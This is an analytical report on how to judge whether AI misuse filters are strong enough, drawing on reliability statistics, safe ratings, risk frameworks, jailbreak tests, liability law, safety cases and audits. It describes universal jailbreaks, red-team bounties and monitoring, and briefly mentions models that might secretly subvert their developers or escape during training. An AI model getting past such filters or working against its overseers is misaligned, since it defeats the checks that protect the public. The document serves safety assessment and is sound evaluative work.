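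Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), applicants should satisfy every objective for their software's level and provide the evidence on request. Before changing approved software, they have to analyse what the change affects and repeat the necessary verification. This process doesn't produce a failure rate for the software, but it is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 because the level depends on how severe a failure would be, so a manufacturer can't assign its flight controls to level E, the lowest, just because it is willing to accept more risk.

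Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. A standard is therefore unlikely to require it, and a company that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Ashmore's view is compatible with Littlewood's conclusion in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

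B's 99.9% is modest in this sense. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only about 16 months of testing to reach even their extreme target. A filter is partly like this, because serious requests for help with weapons are rare but a computer could send 3,000 of them in five minutes. So a standard need not leave out 99.9% just because one in a billion can't be proved. However, the computer's requests may look nothing like a determined attacker's.

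### An attacker who chooses the requests

Ladkin and Littlewood give an example that fits jailbreaks well. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on, and in this mode the software routinely fails at its normal job. A customer who studies years of operating records may find no failures, because nobody used the maintenance mode in normal operation. If the customer's new application occasionally produces that combination of inputs, the software fails despite its clean records.

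A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past a filter on nearly any request. Suppose B's filter stops every dangerous request except those that use one such method, which nobody has discovered yet. B runs 3,000 trials and passes. The filter's real miss rate is the share of attackers who know the method. That share is zero on the day of the test and might be close to 100% a week after somebody posts the method online, so an average miss rate of 0.1% doesn't describe the filter at either time.

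B's 10,000 dangerous requests a year come to about 27 a day. If every attacker learned the method and B took 30 days to notice and fix the problem, about 820 requests would get through, as many as B's stated rate would allow in 82 years. If B fixed it in two days, about 55 would. For this kind of failure, how quickly B fixes the problem matters far more than whether its stated rate is 99% or 99.9%.

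Even if no one has found a universal method, trials can be less independent than they look. Thirty testers might each write 100 variations on their own idea, for a total of 3,000 requests. If the variations on an idea nearly always succeed or fail together, B has effectively tested only 30 ideas, and the bound is 3/30, or 10%, which is no better than A's claim.

Percentages remain useful for measuring how a safeguard performs against people who don't adapt, such as the curious user who asks once and gives up, but a criterion for a capable attacker needs a different unit. Percentages are also an easy way to check that an update hasn't broken the filter.

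### Rating safes by the burglar's effort

Safe makers have always faced attackers who look for the weakest point. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (UL 687, 2011) sorts safes into classes by the attack they withstand. The catalogue entry at Standards.ie lists the classes. Testers attack the door and front face of a TL-15 or TL-30 safe with tools. For the TRTL classes they may also use torches, and for the top class, TXTL-60X6, explosives as well. The suffix X6 means that they attack the body as well as the door.

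*A TL Rated Safe Guide*, from the manufacturer American Security Safes, explains how a TL-15 test works. Two skilled testers study a safe using its manufacturer's drawings, then try to open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches. The safe passes if they haven't succeeded after 15 minutes, counting only the time their tools are in use.

A filter standard could borrow most of this approach from safe ratings. A safe is rated against an attacker who has a specified level of skill and equipment and knows the design, and everyone agrees beforehand what counts as breaking in. Most usefully, the rating measures the effort needed to break in, so nobody has to estimate how many burglaries a safe will face. For a filter, the natural unit would be the working hours that skilled testers need to find a universal jailbreak.

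The 3/*n* rule also applies to hours of testing. If testers spend *H* hours without finding such a method, and each hour is equally likely to produce one, the 95% upper bound on the rate of discovery is 3/*H* per hour. After 3,000 hours without a discovery, the bound is one per 1,000 hours. An equally skilled attacker who works for 50 hours then has at most about a 5% chance of success. A trained virologist with a month to spare has perhaps 160 working hours, which raises the bound to about 15%. So 3,000 hours without a break-in provide much less assurance than they seem to. The assumption that all hours are equal is also rough, because people learn as they work and some are much better than others at finding these methods.

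Once someone finds a jailbreak that gets past a filter, others can copy it with almost no effort, so the first attacker may need 1,000 hours and the second five minutes. This is an important difference from safes, since drilling through one safe doesn't open all the others of the same model.

A safe's owner needs the safe to hold only until someone responds to the alarm:

time to break in > time to detect + time to respond.

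A developer needs to satisfy a similar inequality for each attacker, by noticing suspicious attempts and closing the account before one succeeds. It also needs a limit on how long a successful method keeps working for everybody else. A criterion for a filter should therefore cover the attacker's effort, the time to detection and the time to repair. A developer with a mediocre filter and excellent monitoring might be safer than one with the opposite combination, although monitoring is useless once someone has stolen the model and runs it on their own computers.

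### Deriving the level from a risk tolerance

None of this determines whether the right figure is 50 hours or 5,000. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for deriving such figures. It starts from a risk tolerance, preferably a probability of a given amount of harm per year. Where severity is hard to quantify, the tolerance can be a probability for a described scenario, such as "no more than a 10% chance a year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure".

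The developer then models how an attack would unfold and chooses two indicators to measure. The key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as the model's score on a test of hacking skill. The key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as how often testers can jailbreak the model. The developer pairs each risk threshold with a control threshold. If the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must meet the control threshold, and if they can't, development stops until they can. Any two of the risk tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third.

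Campos and colleagues give one pair, which they label as fictional. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must protect it to "security level 3" to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. They don't show the calculation behind it, but the reasoning that led to a 99.5% filter in the earlier example works here too. Let

- *R* be the tolerated probability of such an attack per year;
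- *f* the number of serious attempts per year;
- *u* the extra chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker gets the model's help;
- *c* the share of attackers that the safeguards stop.

The tolerance holds, approximately, if *f* × *u* × (1 − *c*) ≤ *R*, so the safeguards need

*c* ≥ 1 − *R* / (*f* × *u*).

Suppose that *R* is 1%, *f* is four attempts a year, and experts have linked scores on a hacking test to values of *u*. The figures are invented.

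| Model's score on the hacking test | Extra chance of success, *u* | Share of attackers the safeguards must stop, *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 75% |
| 60% | 5% | 95% |
| 80% | 20% | 98.75% |

The requirement rises with the model's ability, so a filter that is adequate for one model can be inadequate for its successor. The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the limit on *u* for a given set of safeguards. Campos and colleagues observe that developers have few good mitigations against the worst risks, so in practice the safeguards are often fixed and only the model's capabilities can vary. If the safeguards stop 90% of attackers, *u* can be at most 2.5%, which rules out the models in the second and third rows. A's 90% might be defensible for a weak model, provided it means 90% of attackers and not 90% of requests.

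Testing the control threshold is expensive, because each trial is now a whole attack. To show with 95% confidence that the safeguards stop 95% of attackers, a developer would need about 60 independent teams of testers to try to get past them and all fail. To show that they stop 98.75%, it would need 240 teams. If each team worked for 100 hours, that would be 24,000 hours. A big developer could probably afford this, but finding 240 skilled teams would be harder.

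The weakest input is *u*. Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys of experts on which tasks a model must master before it raises an attacker's chances by, say, ten percentage points. But experts may disagree by a factor of 20. One who thinks *u* is 1% at a score of 60% would ask for safeguards that stop 75% of attackers, while another who thinks it is 20% would ask for 98.75%. Campos and colleagues concede that links between capabilities and risk are still hard to establish. Until those links are firmer, the assessor could use the higher, more cautious estimate of *u*.

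Somebody also has to choose *R*. Campos and colleagues think regulators should do this democratically. In the meantime, they want developers to publish their own figure and justify it if it departs from what other industries accept. They report that no AI developer had explicitly set such a tolerance when they wrote, although developers were already setting one implicitly through the safeguards they chose to build.

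### What developers and testers have measured

Anthropic published some of the most detailed tests of misuse filters in early 2025. Its filters, called constitutional classifiers, learn from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The UK AI Security Institute has published figures on expert effort. These measurements describe models that developers have since replaced, so they are more useful as examples of how to design a test than as evidence about current filters.

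| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, bug bounty | 183 participants, an estimated 3,000 hours or more, ten forbidden questions, prototype filter | Nobody found a universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, automated test | 10,000 synthetic attack prompts, with and without an improved filter | 86% succeeded without the filter, 4.4% with it |
| Anthropic, public challenge | 339 participants, an estimated 3,700 hours, eight levels | Four people passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
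| UK AI Security Institute | Experts looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two models released six months apart | About ten minutes for the earlier model, more than seven hours for the later one |

The bug bounty comes closest to a straightforward test of effort. The 3/*H* rule gives an upper bound of about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, for similar testers and that prototype. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic improved it before the public challenge, and the bounty's finding of no universal jailbreak doesn't carry over to the later version. Participants in the challenge found one in about 3,700 hours, which is consistent with the earlier bound. Both figures could support a standard stated in hours if it also specified who the testers are, because anyone could join the public challenge and an hour of a hobbyist's work isn't equivalent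 to an hour of a specialist's.

The automated test has the largest sample but is probably the least informative about a capable attacker. With 10,000 prompts, the sampling error on the 4.4% miss rate is only about 0.4 percentage points either way, but that precision applies only to this collection of prompts. A filter that misses 4.4% would reach SIL 1 at best, and B's target is 44 times stricter. The test would make a good routine check after each update. Its main limitation is that it covers only risks its designers had already defined. This limitation seems to be common, since Yu and colleagues found it in 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

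Anthropic also found that, with the improved filter, the model refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and needed 23.7% more computing power. A standard should require figures like these, since a filter that refuses everything would pass any robustness test.

The institute's figures most resemble the rating of a burglar-resistant safe, and they come from outside the company that built the model. They also show that safeguards can improve by a factor of about 40 in six months. But if the seven hours come from a single successful attack, they support only the claim that the average is at least about 2.3 hours, at 95% confidence. Seven hours is also just one working day, a negligible delay for an attacker with months to spare unless the developer's monitoring caught them the same day. A standard that set a minimum number of hours could still distinguish between developers, whereas one that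 required an unbreakable filter would probably fail them all, since the institute has reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

For newer models, an assessor should look for the same quantities in the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model. The useful entries are the testers' skills and hours, the exact version of the filter, what counted as success, and whether monitoring was switched on. If a system card gives only a percentage of blocked requests, the assessor can't compare it with another company's percentage, because the two companies may have tested with different requests.

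### A draft criterion

Together, these parts form a criterion similar to the rating of a safe. The figures in the last column are invented, only to show what a clause could look like.

| Element | TL-15 safe | Filter against biological-weapons requests |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Two skilled testers with tools and the manufacturer's drawings | Ten testers with expertise in biology or jailbreaking, and full documentation of the filter |
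| Success | An open door or a hole of six square inches | Useful answers to eight of ten secret questions by one method, as judged by outside experts |
| Effort | 15 minutes of working time | 300 working hours each, with no success |
| Detection | Outside the test | Monitoring flags all of 30 undercover accounts within 24 hours |
| Repair | Outside the test | The developer blocks a newly reported method within 72 hours |
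| Cost | Outside the test | At most 0.5% more refusals of ordinary requests |

The ten testers would work for 3,000 hours in total, so a pass would support the bound of one discovery per 1,000 hours. Detecting all thirty undercover accounts would support a detection rate of about 90%. A developer could meet the criterion with any technology. It would have to repeat the test after a significant change to the model or the filter. The testers would need new questions each time, because a developer that knows the old ones can train its filter on them.

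The easiest way to cheat would be to hire poor testers. The organisers could guard against this by first giving the team an older filter that others have already broken. If the team can't break it within a reasonable time, its clean result on the new filter shouldn't count.

The 300 hours would still need the kind of justification that Campos and colleagues describe. Suppose a regulator tolerates at most a 5% chance that a capable attacker gets through, and expects such an attacker to work for 160 hours. The discovery rate must then be below about one per 3,100 hours. Showing this takes about 9,400 hours of testing without a discovery, more than three times what the draft requires. If that is too expensive, the regulator can accept a higher chance of success or require monitoring that catches most attackers within their first 50 hours. With such monitoring, the draft's 3,000 hours would be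 enough for the attackers caught within that time.

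## Weighing process evidence and test evidence in one judgement

An assessor will rarely have results from a test as strict as the draft criterion above. More often the developer supplies an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a frontier safety framework and some red-team results. It may also state, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does, that its approach to frontier risk is "informed by" emerging standards, including ISO 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The certificate and the framework are mostly evidence about process, and people disagree about how much such evidence should count.

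### Conformity as reasonable care

Some legislators have treated conformity to a recognised standard as a large part of reasonable care, the level of care the law expects from a sensible person in the same position. The best argument for this is predictability. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that responsible developers can invest with more confidence if they know that following established safety practices protects them from unexpected lawsuits. They think aviation's documentation rules helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. A legal defence for companies that follow a standard also gives other companies a reason to adopt it.

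A company can comply on paper while ignoring a serious problem. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge let safety problems persist despite formal compliance. They therefore want developers to document how they engage with new risks, and don't claim that a certificate should be treated as conclusive.

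Supporters can reply that the protection need not be absolute. The law can let a prosecutor rebut the presumption of care, or protect only companies that find and fix their own violations. This is a good reply if the company has broken its own rules, but it doesn't help with developer A. A's filter blocks 90% of dangerous requests, exactly as planned, so A has no violation to find.

### Conformity as support for a case

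HSE's treatment of high hazards suggests that conformity has a more limited role, supporting the case for a safeguard but never proving that the safeguard is adequate. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) take a compatible view in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, which recommends combining the systematic methods of risk management standards with the specific measures in frontier safety frameworks.

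An assessor wants both kinds of evidence because a test covers only one version of a filter on one day. Suppose test results leave her 90% confident that a filter was good enough when tested, and the developer's change records make her 95% sure that the same filter is still running. If she gives no credit to untested versions, she can be about 86% confident in the live filter (0.9 × 0.95). If the records leave her only 60% sure, her confidence falls to 54%. If the tests support only 5% confidence, her confidence in the live filter can't exceed 5%, even with perfect records.

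A developer could object that it can't know when it has done enough under this approach, and that two assessors may reach different verdicts on the same file. Publishing the claim, the test and the pass mark beforehand would remove much of the assessors' discretion. A small company with an excellent filter need not fail because it can't afford certification, since the assessor needs the change records and a company can keep good ones without a certificate.

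### Whether fixed levels are premature

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that rules written before anyone understands the risks may be badly designed and hold back progress, and that pressing companies to adopt voluntary standards too early could do the same. He also thinks that moving too slowly could mean tolerating high risks, and that research alone could take decades to mature. He therefore recommends that developers adopt rough commitments early and revise them as problems appear, much as they do with their products. He thinks critics should worry less about missing rigour and more about how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed.

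The argument is stronger against a fixed technical level than against a management process, because a wrong number can stay in force for years. ISO reviews its standards every five years and IEC every three to 12, according to Ziosi and colleagues. If a committee decided in 2026 that a filter must stop 95% of attackers, developers might still cite that figure in 2031, when much better filters could be cheap.

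If no level is published, developers may be held to an unpublished one. In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, the former White House staffer Dean Ball argues that an executive order had in practice created a licensing regime for frontier models, but that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence. He expected the government to keep refusing broad releases until it had some safety standard. Developers have released capable models since then, but a company still can't design a safeguard to meet an unwritten requirement.

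A provisional level would avoid much of the problem Karnofsky describes. For example, the figure could expire after a year unless the regulator renews it. A developer that publishes 95% as its first guess and later revises it is also doing roughly what Karnofsky recommends. His argument therefore counts against binding figures that are hard to change, but much less against asking a developer to name a figure.

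Developers themselves have begun to ask for common levels. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that standards can create "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards". According to the commentator thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027. Such a body could revise a level faster than ISO can, but it would be regulating the companies that founded it.

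### What frameworks and standards each supply

Ziosi and colleagues compare the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with risk management standards, mainly ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894. Their comparison, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in October 2025, also draws on ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in standards generally, and ISO 14971 for medical devices.

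| Stage | What the frameworks add | What the standards add |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Incident reporting, testing by outsiders | Final responsibility with top management, separate oversight, enough resources |
| Risk criteria | Capability thresholds for named risks | Criteria based on consequences and likelihood |
| Finding risks | A ready list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks | A procedure for finding risks that nobody has listed |
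| Analysing risks | Model tests, with early signs that trigger deeper tests | Several complementary methods, including a check on existing controls |
| Deciding | Concrete options, such as stopping development | A documented decision, with risk evaluated before and after safeguards |
| Safeguards | Misuse filters, staged release | A justified plan and a check on the remaining risk |

The frameworks are better at identifying specific risks. A company could follow ISO 31000's general procedure and still overlook biological weapons, while the frameworks list such risks from the start. Meta's framework also links its thresholds directly to whether the company stops development, withholds the model or releases it.

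A ready-made list can also leave out risks. In the version that Ziosi and colleagues examined, OpenAI's framework covered a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A severe risk that nobody can measure yet might not qualify. Under the standards, an organisation should consider the limits of its knowledge when it looks for risks, so a careful user would record such a risk and note the uncertainty.

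The standards are better than the frameworks at requiring reasons. The frameworks seldom explain why a threshold is where it is, or how a test result translates into a probability and severity of harm. Anthropic was among the most explicit, but it said only that it had modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It is also unclear whether the same tier represents the same amount of risk in two different risk areas.

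A developer that followed both documents would name the attack, explain its threshold and check the remaining risk. This would be much better than following either document alone, but it would still not specify how strong the filter must be. The comparison also deliberately leaves ISO/IEC 42001 out of its detailed analysis, so it is useful for deciding what a developer's reasoning should contain but offers little help in deciding how much a certificate should count.

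### What negligence law does with common practice

American courts often use customs and standards to decide whether somebody took reasonable care, but following a custom isn't always enough. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly had none, yet the court found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost for lack of one.

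The same reasoning could apply to A. Suppose, with invented numbers, that most developers' filters block 90% of dangerous requests, that a filter like B's would cost A another $5 million a year, and that it would lower the yearly chance of an attack causing $10 billion in damage by 0.1 percentage points. The filter would prevent an expected $10 million in losses a year, twice its cost. A's defence would be weak if it could say only that other companies did the same, and weaker still under the British test of gross disproportion.

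Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have legal force in the United States. In its profile for generative AI, NIST suggests that a developer prepare a plan to stop developing or deploying a system that poses unacceptable risk. They think a company without such a plan breaches its duty of care and would be liable for the resulting damage.

NIST tells organisations to apply its framework as best suits their needs, so a court would probably treat the lack of a plan for halting an "unacceptable" system as only one piece of evidence of carelessness. The victim would also have to show that the missing plan contributed to the harm. A developer can also write an excellent plan without saying what it finds unacceptable.

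Negligence law also acts mainly after the damage is done. The American nuclear industry's liability is capped at the most insurance it can buy, and Kierans and colleagues note that a catastrophe could cost far more. An assessor can still ask before a release what the court in the tugboat case asked afterwards, which is how much the better safeguard would cost and how much harm it would prevent.

### Colorado's repeal and the Texas statute

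Colorado was the clearest example of a state giving legal weight to a named management-system standard. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) created a rebuttable presumption that a developer had used reasonable care if it complied with its duties under the law and with the attorney general's rules. A separate defence named both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, but conformity alone wasn't enough. The company also had to discover the violation, for example through red teaming or an internal review, and cure it, according to the text reproduced by IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher.

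That defence no longer exists. The governor signed a replacement statute on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists what the legislature removed, including the duty of reasonable care, the compulsory risk management programme and the affirmative defences. An article that still cites Colorado as a reason to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is out of date.

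Even the 2024 law would have had little bearing on catastrophic risk, because its duty of care concerned algorithmic discrimination. The new law covers automated decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and insurance. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary of the bill, companies must give notices, keep records for at least three years and offer human review after an adverse decision.

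Texas still gives some weight to recognised frameworks. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another nationally or internationally recognised risk management framework for AI. The law doesn't name ISO/IEC 42001. A certified developer could argue that the standard qualifies, but a developer whose practices are only "informed by ISO 42001" might not substantially comply.

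The protection matters less than it sounds. A defendant that finds the violation through testing, including red teaming, is protected without following any framework. The Texas law also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it follows a standard, though the attorney general can rebut this. The presumption covers only the care the chapter requires, so it wouldn't obviously help in an ordinary negligence case.

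The law also barely addresses weak filters. It forbids a company to develop or deploy AI with the aim of inciting people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. A developer that carelessly releases a model with a poor filter has no such aim, and the law protects it if someone else uses the model in a prohibited way. Success under the Texas statute is therefore very weak evidence that A's 90% is adequate.

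### An order of work

The assessor has to work out a verdict, since neither the standards nor these laws provide one. The order of the steps matters, because a certificate looks more impressive before anyone has written down what it is supposed to prove.

1. State the threat and the claim. Name the attacker's skills, time and tools, the harm, and the chance of success that the developer says its safeguards allow.
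2. Check the certificate's scope against the safeguard. The model, the filter, the service and any internal use should all be inside it.
3. Find the developer's own risk criteria, with their date, and see whether they use the same unit as the claim.
4. Look for a recognised technical level for this safeguard against this threat. If one exists, check that it is current and that the test fits the attacker.
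5. If none exists, ask for an argument from first principles, supported by test results. It should start from the tolerated harm and work towards the strength the safeguard needs.
6. Record what remains unproven, and what new fact would reopen the judgement.

Suppose developers A and B each claim that a trained biologist with 160 working hours has at most a 5% chance of getting useful help with a weapon. Both hold a certificate, but A's covers all its models and services, while B's covers only its chatbot. B also sells access to the chatbot's model through a programming interface with the same filter.

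So far A looks better. But at the third step, neither criterion matches its claim, because A's 90% and B's 99.9% are shares of requests and the claim is about an attacker. No recognised level exists for such a filter, so the fourth step doesn't help either of them.

A's claim fails at the fifth step. Its filter misses one dangerous request in ten, so an attacker has a 10% chance of success on the first attempt, already twice what A claims to allow, and nothing in the certificate changes that. A could instead argue, for instance, that its model is too weak to help a trained biologist, but it would then need evidence about the model's abilities and would have to withdraw its claim about the filter.

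B has more to work with. Suppose that skilled testers spent 1,000 hours without finding a way past its filter, and that its monitoring caught all of 30 undercover accounts within 24 hours. By the rule from the previous section, the 95% upper bounds are three successes per 1,000 hours of attack and a 10% chance that monitoring misses an attacker. Assuming that a detected attacker gets in one eight-hour working day:

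- an attacker whom monitoring misses works for 160 hours and has up to a 38% chance of success;
- an attacker whom monitoring catches works for eight hours and has up to a 2.4% chance;
- the overall chance is at most 0.1 × 38% + 0.9 × 2.4%, or about 5.9%.

B narrowly fails to support its 5% claim, though the claim may well be true. The calculation also shows the cheapest remedy. If B's monitoring caught another 30 undercover accounts without a miss, the bound on missed attackers would halve to 5%, and the overall chance would fall to about 4.2%. B wouldn't need a better filter. (Two bounds that each hold with 95% confidence hold together with at least 90%, so B should claim no more than that.)

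The assessor would then record several gaps. The calculation assumes that a banned attacker doesn't return under another name, that nobody publishes a working jailbreak, and that the testers are as good as the attacker. B's certificate also provides no evidence about changes to the filter on the programming interface. B could fill that gap with its change log and a short repeat test on that service. The assessor might reasonably conclude that B's safeguard is adequate for the chatbot once it has passed the extra monitoring test, and unproven for the programming interface until B supplies the log and the test results.

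### Signs that the judgement has gone wrong

Dates and units reveal many of the failures. Some signs are visible to an outsider, while others require access to the developer's files.

- The developer set its criterion after the tests. If a filter blocked 93% of requests in March and the document with the 92% target dates from April, the target is no evidence of what the developer would have refused to accept.
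- The claim changes when the evidence falls short, for example from "95% of attackers" to "95% of requests".
- The test covered one version of the filter and customers use another.
- The certificate's scope leaves out the model in question, or the months in which only staff use it.
- The main justification for a level is that competitors have the same one, which is the tugboat owner's argument.
- The test report gives a percentage of blocked requests but leaves out the testers' skills and hours.
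- The manager who answers for the release date also accepts the remaining risk.
- Nobody at the company can describe a test result that would have delayed the release.
- An incident has contradicted an assumption in the argument, and the argument still has its old date.

A single sign doesn't prove that the safeguard is inadequate. A developer can have a good reason for changing a criterion, such as finding that its old test was too easy. The assessor should then ask whether the earlier result would have been better or worse under the new criterion.

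### Safety cases

A convenient form for the judgement about B is a safety case, the structured argument for a system's safety that older industries already use. It breaks the main claim into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. B's would have four smaller claims: that skilled attackers need a long time to get past the filter, that monitoring catches most of them early, that B repairs a known weakness quickly, and that the live system is the one the testers attacked. The first three depend mostly on tests, while an audited management system is most useful for the fourth.

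OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

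The proposal includes some strong checks on the argument itself. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, they work as follows:

- a team member who didn't write the safety case looks for its weaknesses and writes a dissent report with an independent estimate of the risk;
- the training team has to respond to that report;
- senior leaders from research and safety, and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run;
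- auditors get enough access to verify the argument;
- if a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, OpenAI pauses every affected run.

The dissent report is probably the most useful of these for an outside assessor, because it shows which objections the company had heard before it went ahead. The veto addresses a weakness in ISO/IEC 42001, under which one designated manager can accept the remaining risk. But the reviewers are all OpenAI executives, so the veto protects the public only if one of them is willing to stop a commercially important run.

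The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. A safety case under them would therefore argue that a model won't misbehave or escape during training, but wouldn't establish that a misuse filter is good enough for the public. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from one stage to the next, including to public release. OpenAI says it evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. An assessor should ask what level of protection OpenAI considers sufficient, since a well-structured safety case can still argue for a level that is too low.

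### Graded audits

An audit usually ends in a pass or a fail, which doesn't show how much the auditor could see. A graded audit would also report the strength of the evidence. This extra detail seems worth having, since injury rates differed between companies with high and low audit scores even though all of them held the Canadian safety certificate. The grades below are illustrative.

| Grade | What the auditor had | What the audit can support |
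|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents that the developer selected | The argument is coherent |
| 2 | Raw test results and interviews with staff as well | The developer reported its results accurately |
| 3 | Its own tests of the model and safeguards as well | The safeguards performed as claimed at the time |
| 4 | Continuing access to monitoring and change records as well | The safeguards still perform as claimed |

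A high grade would make the auditor's findings more reliable without improving the safeguard. For example, a grade 4 audit of A could establish beyond reasonable doubt that its filter blocks exactly 90% of dangerous requests. An audit report therefore needs separate results for the strength of the evidence and for whether the safeguard meets the required level.

OpenAI has begun an experiment with deeper outside access, signing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026 (thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI says the four organisations' first assessments will complement its safety cases. Depending on the assessment, the organisations can use model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible.

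Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims about whether models could secretly work against the company:

- training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers;
- strong tests and red teaming don't bring out such behaviour;
- models haven't attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims suit an audit because evidence could contradict each of them. For instance, a single subversion attempt in the internal logs would disprove the third. An audit of B's filter could use similar claims, such as "no tester got past the filter in 1,000 hours".

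Apollo's own access might deserve a grade 3, but readers of its two public reports will see less of the evidence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so.

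thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Whether it does matters less to an assessor than what each report says about its own limits. If Apollo reports that it confirmed a claim but had to withhold the evidence, a reader has to rely on Apollo's judgement for that claim, and should give it a lower grade than one whose evidence is public.
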